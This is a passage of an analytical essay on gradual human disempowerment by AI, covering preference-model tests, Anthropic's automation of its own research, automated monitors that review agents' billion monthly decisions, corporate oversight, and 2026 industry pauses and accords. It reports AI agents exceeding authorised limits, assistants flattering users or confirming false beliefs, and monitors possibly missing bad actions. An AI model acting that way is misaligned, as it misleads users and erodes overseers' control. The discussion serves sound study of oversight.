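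Users were apparently much better at recognizing when an action had gone wrong than when a belief was false. This is a problem for critics of gradual disempowerment, who expect people to learn from AI advisers that they are about to lose power. A leader who wrongly believes he is in charge may not notice his mistake, and he may be quite satisfied with the adviser who reassures him.

The critics can reasonably reply that an AI that confirms delusions isn't aligned in the sense the dispute assumes. A head of state also has more reason to choose advisers carefully than a user has to rate a chat carefully. So the ratings are evidence that people won't reliably demand honest AI, but weak evidence about what would happen if they had honest AI.

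Ordinary training may not solve this by itself. Developers often train an assistant using scores from a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and picked the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies picked barely changed as the sets grew. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the preference model didn't reliably favour replies that left the decision with the user.

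Sharma and colleagues suggest how this could matter beyond private life. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If the people in those teams pass on an AI's judgments as their own, and the teams still outperform everyone else, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting what anyone values. The study doesn't test this, and the low rates for software suggest that most paid work with Claude isn't yet done this way.

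### Who does the research at Anthropic?

AI companies have handed over much more of their own work. By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In its August risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said Claude writes a "large majority" of the code it adds to its products and systems. Anthropic also thinks AI makes its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

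How much code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it decides, because a person may have chosen what to build and checked the result. In September 2026 Anthropic published a better measure, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0 AI plays no part. At AL3 it does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it works without any human involvement.

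Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, though it hadn't reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, the level just below leading. The share that Claude leads could therefore rise quickly if people began giving it slightly more general instructions.

Anthropic produced these ratings with its own models, using internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Staff surveys aren't obviously better. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's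 sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even perfect ratings on this scale couldn't show whether oversight had weakened, because the definition of AL4 includes human supervision. At least on paper, that covers a researcher who skims a summary as well as one who reruns every experiment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern that existing data come mostly from tests of what AI can do, which may not show whether people can keep overseeing AI research as it speeds up. They therefore propose measuring oversight as well as automation.

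### Checking a billion decisions

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that together they made more than a billion decisions that month. If people had spent ten seconds approving each decision, Anthropic would have needed more than 17,000 full-time employees to do it.

Mint reports that an online monitor checks each action, usually within seconds, before the agent can carry it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a human.

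Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in a thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which the system sends roughly one in every one or two million to people. The agents also get human attention when somebody assigns their tasks and uses the results, but most of the checking is now delegated too.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost control. Anthropic's staff can presumably change what the monitor blocks, and an owner who sets the rules for a good monitor may have more control than one who reads a few hundred decisions herself. Greenblatt has much the same arrangement in mind when he says people needn't approve everything. But it makes the monitor's accuracy very important. A low rate of blocked decisions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of the bad decisions, and the override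 rates that RAND wants to track are ambiguous in the same way.

The strain on human reviewers is easier to interpret. The Next Web reports that as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the bottleneck, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law. If people still write as much code as before, but that is now only 20% of the total, reviewers have five times as much to read.

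This is good evidence that people at Anthropic were still checking the code, because skipping the review would have removed the wait. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe should also appear at this point. The company can hire more reviewers, accept the delay, let AI do more of the reviewing, or have people read less carefully. Only the last clearly weakens oversight, but it is also the easiest to do without anyone deciding to.

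### From doing the work to checking it

Other companies have also delegated a lot, although the trend isn't always upward. Anthropic separates automation, in which users hand Claude a whole task, from augmentation, in which they work on it together. In a 2025 report, Anthropic classed nearly eight in ten business interactions as automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Automation had also overtaken augmentation on Claude's consumer site, but augmentation was ahead again in Anthropic's next report, with data up to November 2025. These categories describe only the exchange with Claude, so they don't show whether an employee checks the answer before the company uses it.

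For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies, mainly in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing, and interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers. Across the uses of AI they examined, workers were moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them. For instance, doctors reviewed notes that AI had drafted from recordings of appointments, and lawyers reviewed clauses that it had found.

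For example, drug companies once took up to 12 months after a clinical trial to prepare an application for approval, and had cut this to about six. One of them, BMS, hoped to reach three or four by having AI draft sections that would otherwise require input from many experts. An experienced employee who knew what a good application looked like would still have to check the draft, because a novice couldn't tell whether it was right.

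Some companies deliberately limited what AI could decide. One technology firm used a language model to sort customers' inquiries but had older software send fixed replies, because the firm couldn't predict exactly what the model would write.

Armstrong and Shah didn't find significant layoffs associated with these uses. Near the end of their research, companies began to discuss agents that could act without a request for each step, for example by quoting a price for insurance. Armstrong and Shah regarded the agents they saw as an incremental change from earlier office software, and expected people to remain in the loop for most tasks. That conclusion may not last, because they studied large, established companies, which change slowly, and saw only the beginning of agent use. They acknowledge that new companies that organise work completely differently could bring a bigger change. Google helped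 to fund the research.

Armstrong and Shah also describe how supervision could weaken even if the job title stays the same. A worker can use AI to produce something that looks impressive, and colleagues who trust her are unlikely to find the errors or trace them back to her. They suggest random checks, as in airport security, to keep reviewers attentive.

Repetition may make the problem worse. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August 2026 paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may pay less attention each time. They also warn that supervisors may lose their skills, as the hammer factory did. The argument is plausible but does not rest on measurements. The MIT study found no consistent change in the skills that jobs required at the companies it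 covered, though three years may be too short for skills to disappear.

### A rule for weapons

Armed forces have formal rules about who may decide. A US Defense Department directive reissued in January 2023 required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It didn't require a person to approve each target, and it defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials had to approve many such weapons before development and again before the armed forces could use them.

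Under the rule, people therefore exercise control by choosing which weapons to build and when to activate them. A commander who understands what a weapon will do can keep control this way, even if the weapon makes thousands of choices on its own. But the directive doesn't measure how much judgment anyone exercises in practice, and a commander under attack may have very little time for it.

### Does competition make people delegate more?

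War is also one of the clearest examples of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues fear. CBS News reports that people take part in most or all military decisions today, but argues that if one side lets AI decide in battle, its enemies will have to do the same or be slower. This is a reasonable prediction, but the article doesn't report a test of it.

The race games of Domingos and Han come closer to a test, but the players never decide whether to let an AI choose for them. Their behaviour shows at most that competition can make people less cautious.

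A direct experiment would vary the competition and keep everything else the same. Researchers could have teams run a simulated company with an AI that makes better decisions than they do. Some teams would be paid for their own results, and others only if they beat a rival. If competition drives delegation, the second group should hand over more decisions. To test the stronger claim, researchers would also have to offer an option that was more profitable but impossible to reverse, and see whether competing teams chose it more often.

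The MIT study offers some indirect evidence against strong competitive pressure so far. Armstrong and Shah found a lot of variation in how companies deployed AI and in how individual workers used it, and they concluded that managers had substantial discretion. If competition left companies no choice, one would expect similar companies to use AI in similar ways. The study is only weak evidence about later pressure, because AI in these companies still needed people to check it. A company gains little by removing its reviewers while they are catching serious mistakes, so the pressure to remove them will be tested when they seldom find any.

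### Could anyone take the decisions back?

None of these figures measures how long a company would need to restore human decision-making, or how much business it would lose in the meantime. Anthropic's index would give the same score to any two firms in which AI leads 26% of the research. One might keep its researchers in practice by having them run a project without AI every few months, while the other might have stopped hiring junior researchers two years ago and no longer be able to explain how its main systems work.

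The MIT study identifies several trends that could make a reversal harder. Companies increasingly bought AI tools instead of building their own, so they felt less need to develop expertise in them. Some AI features arrived in software that companies already used, so neither managers nor workers had decided to adopt them. In software, companies have also hired fewer junior workers, though Armstrong and Shah say it is unclear whether AI is the cause. If this continued, there would eventually be fewer experienced people to check the AI's work or replace it.

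Keeping those people wouldn't be enough. Suppose a company's programmers are as skilled as ever and write as much code as before, but AI now writes 80% of the total. If the company stopped using AI, its output of code would fall by 80% until it hired more programmers, while its rivals kept using AI. The company would still be able to make its own decisions without AI, but it might not survive doing so.

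Greenblatt and Davidson expect people to let AI make almost every decision, and so do Kulveit and colleagues, so a rise in Anthropic's figure from 26% to 90% would fit both views. Distinguishing between them would require evidence from companies or governments that tried to take back important decisions, including how much they lost by trying.

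## Would the people in charge see it coming and stop it?

To take decisions back, an owner has to notice in time that she is losing control of them. If her rivals have handed over the same decisions, she may also need them to hold back. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument are hopeful about both. Greenblatt thinks people will ask aligned AI what is about to happen to their power, and Davidson thinks the few people who matter most could agree on how to respond.

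### An AI that adds no wisdom

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to doubt that the advice would help. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that serves unwise people's preferences doesn't make them wiser. He offered it as the pessimistic half of an argument with himself, and said he wasn't sure what he thought.

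One of Byrnes's examples is Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela. Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, and Byrnes says all of them would have told him that price controls would hurt the country. He didn't ask, or didn't listen, or wasn't trying to do what was best for Venezuela. Byrnes sees no reason to think Chávez would have treated an AI adviser differently. Religious fundamentalists wouldn't use an AI with a reputation for talking people out of their faith. Someone who badly wants to believe something may listen to AI systems debate it and come away only with better excuses for believing it.

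In another example, US officials, by Byrnes's account, outlawed COVID testing early in the pandemic. An AI would have told them not to if they had asked whether to do it, but he thinks nobody in a bureaucracy asks that question. Junior staff ask what the standard procedure is, and their superiors ask which decision is least likely to embarrass them. An aligned AI could answer both questions honestly without changing the outcome.

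These examples are weaker evidence against Greenblatt than they seem, because his argument only requires people to be wise about their own power. Price controls hurt Venezuelans, but Chávez remained president until he died. A better example would be a ruler who lost his position because he ignored good advice. Some rulers have, but people are probably more careful about their own jobs than about public policy.

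Byrnes's deeper objection is that a disastrous outcome doesn't prove an AI wasn't aligned with its user, because a person's preferences can conflict. He thinks Christiano reasons roughly as if it does. A leader may want to stay in power for decades and also want to avoid thinking about anything that threatens his beliefs. An AI that respects the second wish is still following his preferences, even if he ends up powerless or dead. The AI can also influence which wish he acts on by making one consequence of a decision more noticeable than another.

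Developers could respond by training AI to favour the preferences that people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes accepts that this might work, but the wisdom would then come from the developers. He sees three difficulties. First, people who aren't yet wise will decide whether to build and use such an AI. Second, ranking a person's preferences is philosophically hard. Third, an AI designed to make its users wiser is manipulating them to some extent, so its developers have to get it right the first time. He could think of replies to all three but wasn't sure he believed them.

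Kulveit had a similar worry. He thought an AI that starts with conflicting values and tries to work out what they imply could reach almost any conclusion, including very bad ones. But he added that existing AI systems already seem to do a lot of this, and the results sometimes look surprisingly sane.

The number of people who have to listen also matters. A participant in the same discussion had argued that even if only a few people followed good advice, they could still protect their share of the future. Byrnes replied that some problems need nearly everybody to follow it. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to protect oversight, and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race continues. If each decision-maker independently has a 95% chance of taking the advice, the chance that all of them take it is about 86% with three decision-makers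 and about 36% with twenty.

Davidson partly conceded the point when a commenter raised Byrnes's argument under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He distinguished a future in which everyone dies from one that is much worse than it could have been, and found it more plausible that AI advisers would give too little warning of the second. Total disempowerment could take either form, since people can be comfortable without any say.

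Even leaders who clearly see disempowerment coming may not be able to stop it. In a podcast interview posted by Wilbin, David Duvenaud points out that the English aristocrats who mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution could see the change happening. They also needed a useful way to respond.

### A century of wealth

A leader might also understand exactly what is coming and accept it. For example, he might take a century of wealth and power and let his AI run his domain without restriction afterwards, because he cares more about those hundred years than about what follows.

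How good the deal has to be depends on how much he discounts the future. Suppose he values power a little less for each year he has to wait for it, at a continuous rate of r a year. Then a share e^(−100r) of everything he values lies beyond the hundredth year. If the deal increases his power by a fraction b throughout the century, he gains from it when:

(1 + b) × (1 − e^(−100r)) > 1

| Yearly discount rate | Extra power he needs during the century |
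|---|---|
| 0.5% | 154% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.7% |

A leader who discounts power at 5% a year would give up all power after the century in exchange for almost nothing. A leader who cares only about his own lifetime, and expects to die within the century, would give it up in exchange for nothing.

The defender of Kulveit and colleagues' paper who described this bargain thought others might have to make it too to stay "solvent". A patient leader who wants power in 2200 has to survive until then, but an impatient rival may use his extra power to outbid or conquer her in thirty years. The defender thought the race to develop AI already worked like this.

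But it isn't obvious why giving away the distant future would make anyone stronger today. If her AI is aligned, the patient leader could do everything else her rival does and have the AI return her domain to her at the end. Davidson raised a similar objection. He thought the story involved misaligned AI, because otherwise a leader could hand their domain to an AI that represented their interests.

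The defender denied this and said that circumstances can force people to choose between short-term and long-term goals. But the defender mainly worried that safe AI would perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competitors wouldn't use the safe kind even if they knew how to build it. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because the bargain gives the impatient leader an advantage only if keeping an AI answerable to people in a hundred years slows it down now. If the alignment tax (the performance lost by making AI safe) is close to zero, he may still give his domain away, but he gains no advantage for the patient leader to match.

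Davidson considered a smaller version of the bargain, in which a group raises its relative status by 5% for twenty years and adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe afterwards. He thought most people would refuse because they would expect to live very long and wonderful lives, which should make them more cautious. This is plausible for people who expect to bear the risk personally. But if twenty groups each accepted an independent 1% risk, the combined risk would be about 18%, and their gains in status would largely cancel out, as the companies' gains did in the repeated hand-offs example.

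### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson seriously tried to argue that people wouldn't see disempowerment coming. In the first version of his story, about twenty companies develop leading AI systems, several power blocs have their own, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the systems for particular customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it isn't fully aligned, and anyone who uses it gains a large advantage over anyone who doesn't.

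People then adopt beliefs that make sense of what they are already doing. Some decide it's fine for an AI to pursue its own preferences when it can get away with it. Others come to believe that AI *should* succeed humanity, or say they don't care what happens twenty years from now. People increasingly want AI that doesn't trouble them with warnings, and they treat warnings from other people as attacks on their status.

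People who still want the truth lose influence because they are less enthusiastic about AI and so start fewer AI companies. Those who do start one want to feel that they are acting sensibly, so their beliefs change too. In this version, the elite is a large, divided group of company staff, owners and officials. They don't expect to die, but nobody will ever use the universe for anything humans value. Davidson thinks this loss gives them only a weak selfish reason to stop.

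His second version assumes that alignment has been solved, so it bears more directly on the dispute. In it, developers know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because truthful AI makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. A company that doesn't want to admit this internally may deceive its own owners and employees. Governments want AI that justifies whatever they are doing to compete. A few honest people can still copy their rivals' strategies and keep their share of the world's wealth, but Davidson supposes that this share is under 1%. If people vote on how to use the stars, the honest minority loses.

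He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but it did not worry him greatly. One problem is that owners could have aligned AI make as much money as possible and then spend it on what they want. The only reason he could find for them not to do so was a belief that AI should succeed humanity, which he called a weak answer. He also doubted that culture would change so much, because it often changes when an older generation dies, and he expects that to stop happening. A commenter replied that older people usually lose their influence long before they die, when they stop working and lose touch with the people who produce culture. That would happen to nearly everyone once AI did the work.

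Davidson also doubted that the market would be so hostile to truth that nobody could get a warning. AI has to be truthful about things that people can check, and this might carry over to things they can't. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want the truth, and the companies could use honest models internally even if they sold flattering ones.

The argument from checking seems the weakest of these. A company will soon notice if its AI writes code that doesn't work, but nobody can check for decades whether the AI's reassurances about human control were true. In Davidson's own story, the AI systems are reliable where people can verify what they say, but they play down future risks. In Anthropic's consumer data, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief. The point about internal use is stronger, because the chief executive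 of an AI company can insist on an honest model whatever customers prefer.

One commenter suggested that AI systems that produced the most engaging culture might persuade people that AI should take over, much as writers like Voltaire persuaded kings and nobles to give up some of their power. Voltaire was so much wittier than the aristocracy's defenders that the French court read him anyway. But the commenter was fairly hopeful, because AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favoured humans paid for only 1% of the AI that wrote such material, their work might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and human readers would probably like it more. The commenter also thought that Voltaire had succeeded partly because he was right.

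Kulveit thought that Davidson relied too much on consumers to keep culture in check. Culture largely forms people's preferences, which economists usually take as given, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence what people want to buy. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI that produced it. He also thought that a belief which made powerful people ineffective would cause them to lose influence and so wouldn't spread far. That reassurance doesn't extend to beliefs that make people better at competing, and a belief that AI should inherit everything might do so, because its followers would hand over decisions without hesitation.

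### Would there be time to react?

Davidson suggests people could wait and deal with the problem as it appears. If AI systems or a group of humans tried to seize power, the danger might not be obvious until it was too late. A gradual loss of control would give people time to study it, and they would have powerful AI to help them. If everyone were about to lose everything, everyone would also have a strong reason to stop it.

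Davidson thinks partly aligned AI, such as AI that is flattering or careless, might not last long enough to disempower people. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, could work on alignment for years while disempowerment unfolded. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. This depends on somebody assigning enough of them to the problem, and in Davidson's own pessimistic story, people gradually lose interest in alignment.

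*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that humanity could lose its last realistic way out long before anyone dies, which is a reason not to wait. It quotes a researcher known as davidad, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, only one to five years away. These are one person's guesses, and nobody knows how to measure the point of no return. But even if both estimates are wrong, the gap between them matters, because people might live in comfort for a decade or more after their last chance to change course.

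The owner of the hammer factory had years to reverse the arrangement. She could have done so easily in the second year, but it was working well and she had no reason to. By the sixth year she had a reason, but reversing it would have meant losing her customers. A slow process therefore helps only if people act on a forecast, while reversal is still easy.

### What makes agreement easier, and what makes it harder?

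Sometimes a leader who sees the danger can't prevent it alone, because if she refused to hand over decisions to AI, she would only lose customers or territory. She then needs her rivals to refuse as well. Davidson is fairly optimistic that rivals can coordinate, because the leaders are few, deal with each other repeatedly and would have AI to help them negotiate. He adds that governments can regulate the companies. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate, and said that "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if it is hard, but that people may be fine if it is easy.

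Verification is one of the main obstacles. Suppose two countries agree to limit what their AI systems may do, and each asks its own AI to check the other's. A proper check would require the first country's AI to inspect all the code and training data behind the second country's AI. The second country refuses, because the inspecting AI might give its owner an advantage by reporting what it learned. It would let in an inspector it trusted, but it can't trust the first country's AI without inspecting it first. Davidson calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. A neutral inspector that both sides had helped to build might solve it, though one side would still have to allow inspection before the other.

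A promise is also more credible if the person making it can't break it. Davidson notes that the strongest commitments might require countries to hand full military power to AI, which people would be reluctant to do. This is an awkward remedy for gradual disempowerment, because countries would be making a very large transfer of power to AI in order to prevent many small ones.

Some parties may refuse to negotiate. Davidson cites Israel and the Palestinians, and Russia and Ukraine, as examples of how people can reject a deal that seems to benefit both sides because they find the other side's beliefs or past actions intolerable. Better advice might not change their minds. In democracies, the checks that stop one person from taking too much power also increase the number of people who have to agree.

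The defender who described the century of wealth added another obstacle, which is that cooperation creates a gain without settling who should get it. Suppose that two AI companies would end up with 40 and 20 units of value if they raced, and with 100 between them if they held back. They could divide the 100 in at least three reasonable ways:

| Principle | Leading company | Trailing company |
|---|---|---|
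| No agreement | 40 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Equal shares of the gain from agreeing | 60 | 40 |
| In proportion to what each would get by racing | 67 | 33 |

Both companies do better under any of these than by racing. But if the leader insists on 67 and the trailing company insists on 50, they are demanding 117 between them and won't reach a deal. A pause in AI development raises the same difficulty. It preserves the lead of whoever is ahead, so the trailing company might reasonably ask to catch up first.

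### Who slowed down in 2026?

The leading AI companies have given some early evidence of how much restraint to expect. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

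*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race in which the leader can gain by pausing even while the firm behind keeps racing, so a conditional pledge may still have some value. But firms that are level can also pause in that model, whereas under Anthropic's new policy a company level with its rivals keeps going. The original pledge would have been most valuable in a close race, which is also when keeping it would have set Anthropic back the most.

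Companies did pause some training and testing later in the year, after their own AI agents went beyond what they were authorised to do. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

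Neither company made its pause conditional on what the other did, so each risked falling behind. That risk was real but modest. In Greenblatt's hypothetical race between two companies, where either could be up to three months ahead, a two-week delay reduces a company's chance of winning from 50% to about 42%. The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

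Later that month, after another incident, OpenAI went further and suspended other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved software tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

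This is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product and made resuming training depend on a condition rather than a date. But its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. Investors also may not have punished OpenAI much. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That was only a target, but a company that can still hope to raise money on those terms can probably afford to delay a product.

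The companies had good selfish reasons for these pauses. An AI that ignores its limits can expose its developer to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so the developer bears much of the harm. In the example of repeated hand-offs, companies also held back when enough of the loss fell on themselves. The 2026 pauses fit the critics' view that self-interest can produce restraint without an agreement, but they are weaker evidence of what companies would do when the loss falls mostly on others.

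On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed a more collective approach: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to set a pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

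A rival promised to match the part of the proposal that didn't require anyone to slow down. This could still make promises to slow down easier to trust, because evaluators inside each company could see whether it was keeping them. But by early October the companies hadn't agreed on a pace, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

A shared commitment followed on 29 September, when Donald Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All six took on the same obligations at once, so none of them had to go first. But the accord is voluntary, the government can't enforce it in court, and auditors cost a large company very little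 compared with a delayed model. On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Within a week he had named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". It was still too early to tell whether the promises would last.

The United States and China have done less. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither side accepted a limit on its AI that the other could match, and Trump said the day after the announcement that the US wasn't going to be "putting on brakes". The talks create the repeated dealings that Davidson counts on, and a channel for incidents could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but the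 talks don't yet show that either country would give anything up.

### Stopping people from using AI

Pausing AI development is probably easier to arrange than limiting how much people delegate to AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asks how people who can't coordinate to stop building more capable AI could coordinate to stop using it. A handful of companies train the leading models, but nearly every firm, government department and household could gain by letting those models make some decisions, so each would have a reason to evade a rule against it.

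Rules that require human oversight could also be easy to satisfy without much real oversight. A supervisor has little reason to object if she knows that the AI understands the decision better than she does and that she may lose her job if she keeps slowing it down. An AI that needs a human signature could find somebody willing to sign. The owners of the hammer factory and its competitors might all follow such a rule and still hand over their purchasing departments to AI.

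The steps taken in 2026 didn't limit how many decisions companies could hand to AI, apart from OpenAI's temporary halt on some uses of its most capable models. In the same month as Amodei's proposal, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development. The pauses followed incidents in which AI had gone beyond its limits, and an AI that does exactly what its company wants won't cause such an incident. The company could keep delegating for years without anything prompting it to stop and check whether it could still manage without the AI.
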